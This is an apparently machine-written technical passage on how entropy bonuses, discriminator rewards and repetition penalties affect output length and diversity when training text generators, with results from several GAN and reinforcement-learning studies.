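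One remedy is to leave improbable tokens out of the entropy calculation. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) does this and adjusts the entropy bonus's weight automatically during training. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) also adapts the weight, and shows that a model's initial entropy depends heavily on the base model, the dataset and the sampling temperature. A weight that worked in one project may therefore be wrong for another.

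### What the bonus does to length

The entropy of a whole text is the sum of the entropies at each token, so a summed bonus grows with each additional token. At 2 nats per token and α = 0.01, the bonus is 0.5 for a 25-token text and 4 for a 200-token text. That difference of 3.5 far exceeds the short text's 0.28 advantage in average score in the illustration from the section on length. An α of about 0.0008 would be enough to cancel that advantage.

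But the bonus keeps growing past the dataset's usual length. At α = 0.01, a 1,000-token text gets a bonus of 20, so the generator gains by writing longer texts unless the discriminator's score falls by more than the bonus rises. A summed bonus therefore replaces pressure towards short texts with pressure towards long ones, and the two cancel only at a carefully chosen weight.

If the software averages the entropy over tokens, both texts get a bonus of 0.02, so the longer text no longer gets a larger one. An averaged bonus can still make texts end earlier, because the end-of-text token is usually one of the improbable tokens whose probability it raises. With the flattening from the α = 0.1 column, an end-of-text probability of 0.1% rises to about 0.17%, and the chance of an early stop within 200 tokens rises from 18% to 28%. A very large bonus has the opposite effect because it pushes the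 distribution toward uniform. In a uniform distribution over 50,000 tokens, the end-of-text token has a probability of 0.002%, so almost every text runs to the length cap.

Work on reasoning models also connects entropy with length. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) encourages longer chains of reasoning by adding an entropy term to the multiplier for each token's update. *PEAR* (2025) uses entropy as a signal to control the length of a model's reasoning without a token budget. Longer reasoning can help solve a problem, but a story that goes on too long is a worse imitation of the dataset.

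### Two early experiments with text

Two systems from 2018 encouraged variety with a learned reward. Both used small recurrent networks without large-scale pretraining, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the maximum-entropy method directly. A small network gives each word a reward, and the rewards add up to R(y). Training raises R for dataset texts and lowers it for generated ones, on the assumption that dataset texts follow the distribution p(y) = e^R(y)/Z. The generator then maximises

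E[ R(y) ] + H(π) = −KL(π ‖ p) + log Z

The generator's best response is therefore p itself. Without the entropy bonus, its best response would be to always produce the single text with the highest reward. The bonus needs a weight of exactly 1 here because the reward represents log p, not a ratio that already includes the generator's probability.

The table shows their BLEU-4 results. "Quality" scores generated texts against human ones, and "coverage" scores human texts against generated ones, so a generator that leaves out common kinds of human text gets a low coverage score.

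| Texts | Quality, captions | Coverage, captions | Quality, film reviews | Coverage, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training | 0.498 | 0.551 | 0.304 | 0.316 |
| SeqGAN | 0.511 | 0.513 | 0.315 | 0.299 |
| LeakGAN | 0.699 | 0.549 | 0.358 | 0.318 |
| Shi and colleagues | 0.586 | 0.660 | 0.352 | 0.347 |
| Human | 0.598 | 0.649 | 0.355 | 0.357 |

LeakGAN scored higher than human text on quality but lower on coverage, as a generator that repeats a few safe patterns would. The maximum-entropy system came close to human text on both measures. People judged its film reviews to be human-written 46% of the time, compared with 39% for LeakGAN's and 70% for real ones, although each system contributed only 20 sentences.

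Shi and colleagues suggest that the entropy term may explain the gain in variety, but they didn't train a version without it. Their system also differed from SeqGAN by rewarding each word separately. On the artificial task with 20-token sequences, it scored 6.91, slightly better than LeakGAN but worse than ordinary next-token training at a low sampling temperature. The film reviews were single sentences of 17 to 25 words, so those results provide little evidence about length drift.

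The diversity-promoting GAN of Xu and colleagues rewards novelty more directly. Its discriminator is a language model, and the reward for a word is its surprisal:

R(word) = −log D( word | text so far )

Training makes the discriminator assign low probability to dataset texts and high probability to generated texts. When the generator overuses a phrase, the discriminator learns to predict it, and the phrase gets a lower reward. This is close to an entropy bonus because if the discriminator had learned the generator's distribution exactly, the average reward would be the generator's entropy.

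Xu and colleagues tested a reward averaged over each sentence, a separate reward for each word, and the product of the two. The table gives the number of words generated and the number of different three-word sequences, both in thousands.

| Training | Words, Yelp | Different sequences, Yelp | Words, film dialogue | Different sequences, film dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training | 151.2 | 6.6 | 81.1 | 6.3 |
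| Sentence reward | 438.6 | 15.7 | 112.2 | 8.5 |
| Word reward | 271.9 | 29.0 | 79.4 | 11.4 |
| Both | 406.8 | 49.6 | 97.3 | 19.1 |

On Yelp reviews, the combined reward produced 7.5 times as many different sequences, but also 2.7 times as many words. Greater length explains only part of the gain, because the number of different sequences per 1,000 words also rose, from 44 to 122. On film dialogue, the word reward increased variety by 81% with slightly fewer words. The longer reviews fit the argument about the sign of the reward. Surprisal is never negative, and the method adds up the rewards for the remaining words of a sentence, so continuing the sentence usually increases the total. Xu and colleagues don't report the length of the human reviews, so it's unclear whether the extra words brought the output closer to the dataset or took it further away.

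Raters ranked the system first for diversity and first overall on all three datasets. For fluency, it ranked ahead of next-token training but behind SeqGAN. The reward does little to prevent nonsense, because a word that appears in neither the dataset nor the generator's texts can also be surprising. Xu and colleagues alternated these updates with training on human text, which probably kept the output fluent.

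### Entropy bonuses with pretrained models

In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with pretrained models of up to 3 billion parameters. They trained T5 models to summarise news articles and solve mathematics problems, using next-token training, Ho and Ermon's adversarial method, and IQLearn. They varied the weight of the entropy term in the first two and measured quality and Self-BLEU.

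On summaries, encouraging variety with a weight of 0.1 had "catastrophic" results for large models, with both next-token training and the adversarial method. On mathematics, a larger weight greatly reduced the accuracy of models trained on next-token prediction.

IQLearn improved quality slightly and variety more. It uses no discriminator and can train on dataset texts alone. Its loss is the next-token loss plus a term that ties each token's log-probability to the change in an estimated value of the rest of the text. Wulfmeier and colleagues suspect that considering the entropy of the whole text helps. A bonus computed separately at each token does not reward a word for leaving many good continuations open.

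Their experiments also provide evidence on length from a language model, unlike the control-task studies of reward bias. The adversarial method gave every token a positive reward. Without an added next-token loss, a T5 model often wrote summaries of the maximum length, and its summaries shared fewer words with the reference summaries than when the loss was included. They explain that negative rewards can teach a generator to stop immediately. They didn't compare positive and negative rewards in otherwise identical runs, but the long summaries agree with the arithmetic for summed rewards.

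Adversarial training still worked with T5 only when it started from a model already trained on the dataset, and it was very hard to stabilise with PaLM2, a larger family of models.

Wiliński and colleagues cite this work but have no separate entropy term in their objective. Their KL penalty contains an entropy bonus, which didn't prevent length growth in the frozen run. In the music experiment, the entropy bonus didn't preserve diversity without the discriminator. An entropy bonus of ordinary size may therefore be too weak to preserve diversity by itself.

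### How fast entropy falls in current reinforcement learning

The best measurements of entropy loss come from training on problems with checkable answers. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models with three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The relationship fitted the formula

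performance = −a · e^H + b

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Performance can't rise above b − a, its value when the entropy reaches zero. Whether low entropy causes this plateau is less certain, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to conflicting findings.

Entropy falls when the tokens that earn above-average rewards are already probable. For example, a model might choose between two words with probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the more probable word scores better, an update might move the probabilities to 95% and 5%, which lowers the entropy from 0.33 to 0.20 nats. If the less probable word scores better, the update might instead move them to 80% and 20%, which raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.50 nats.

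Some of the drop in entropy doesn't depend on the reward. Many algorithms limit, or clip, the relative change in a token's probability during an update. With a limit of 20%, a token at 80% can rise to 96%, but a token at 1% can only rise to 1.2%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the upper limit lowers entropy even when rewards are random, while the lower limit raises it. Tuning these limits could therefore also help maintain entropy when the reward comes from a discriminator.

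*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* finds that ordinary entropy bonuses bring little gain in this setting, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that models have reached strong performance both with and without them. Cui and colleagues instead restrict updates for the tokens that contribute most to the drop in entropy. The *Recipe* page for these methods in the documentation of verl, a training library, reports average improvements over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

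Controlling entropy doesn't guarantee a stable length. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run that used one of these methods and did well early on, but its response length later collapsed. In a run without the method, entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated.

All these experiments rewarded correct answers, so applying them to a style discriminator is an inference. A program that checks answers gives a correct answer the same reward however common it becomes, much as a frozen discriminator would. A refitted discriminator can instead raise entropy. In the three-phrase example, it gives the rare phrase C the highest score, and moving the model to the dataset's shares raises entropy from 0.90 to 1.03 nats. Training against a refitted discriminator should therefore lose less entropy than training on correct answers, if the refitting keeps up with the model. That isn't guaranteed, since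 Caccia and colleagues observed a sharp drop in entropy in early text GANs.

Lost entropy is hard to restore. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) reports that low entropy limits the size of the policy gradient. A phrase the generator no longer writes may never return for much the same reason.

### Penalties for repeated phrases

A more direct approach is to subtract a penalty for repeated word sequences from the reward, such as

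R(y) = D(y) − w · seq-rep-4(y)

where w is the weight of the penalty. A literature search found no experiment that added such a penalty to a discriminator's reward for prose. The formula itself shows several ways in which a generator could avoid the penalty without becoming less repetitive.

If a story consists of "The rain fell softly" three times in a row, five of its nine four-word sequences are repeats, and the penalty at w = 0.5 is 0.28. If the sentences end in "softly", "slowly" and "gently" instead, no four-word sequence occurs twice and the penalty is zero, though a reader would still notice the repetition. Counting three-word sequences would detect it, but would also penalise names and ordinary phrases. The rule against repeated chords in the music experiment had the same weakness.

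A generator can also repeat itself across texts instead of within them. A reward for diversity within each text doesn't penalize a stock phrase that appears once in every story. Comparing the eight outputs for each prompt would detect this, but the generator could then learn eight different openings and reuse them for every prompt. A discriminator that judges several texts together has the same problem if it only compares answers to one prompt.

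The penalty may also make length collapse worse. If each repeated sequence lowers the reward by 0.01, a 400-word story with ten of them loses 0.10, while a story that stops after 50 words probably loses nothing. Penalizing the share of repeated sequences instead of their number reduces the shorter story's advantage but doesn't remove it, because the share also tends to rise with length.

Human writing also contains repetition, so a penalty that pushes the repetition rate to zero makes the generator's output less like the dataset. Penalising only the excess over the dataset's own rate, measured on texts of similar length, would spare ordinary refrains and reduce the advantage of stopping early. It would still miss sentences that repeat "The rain fell" with a different adverb each time, such as "softly", "slowly" or "gently". A learned novelty reward such as Xu and colleagues' is more likely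 to catch this pattern, because a language model can learn to predict "The rain fell" even when the next word changes.
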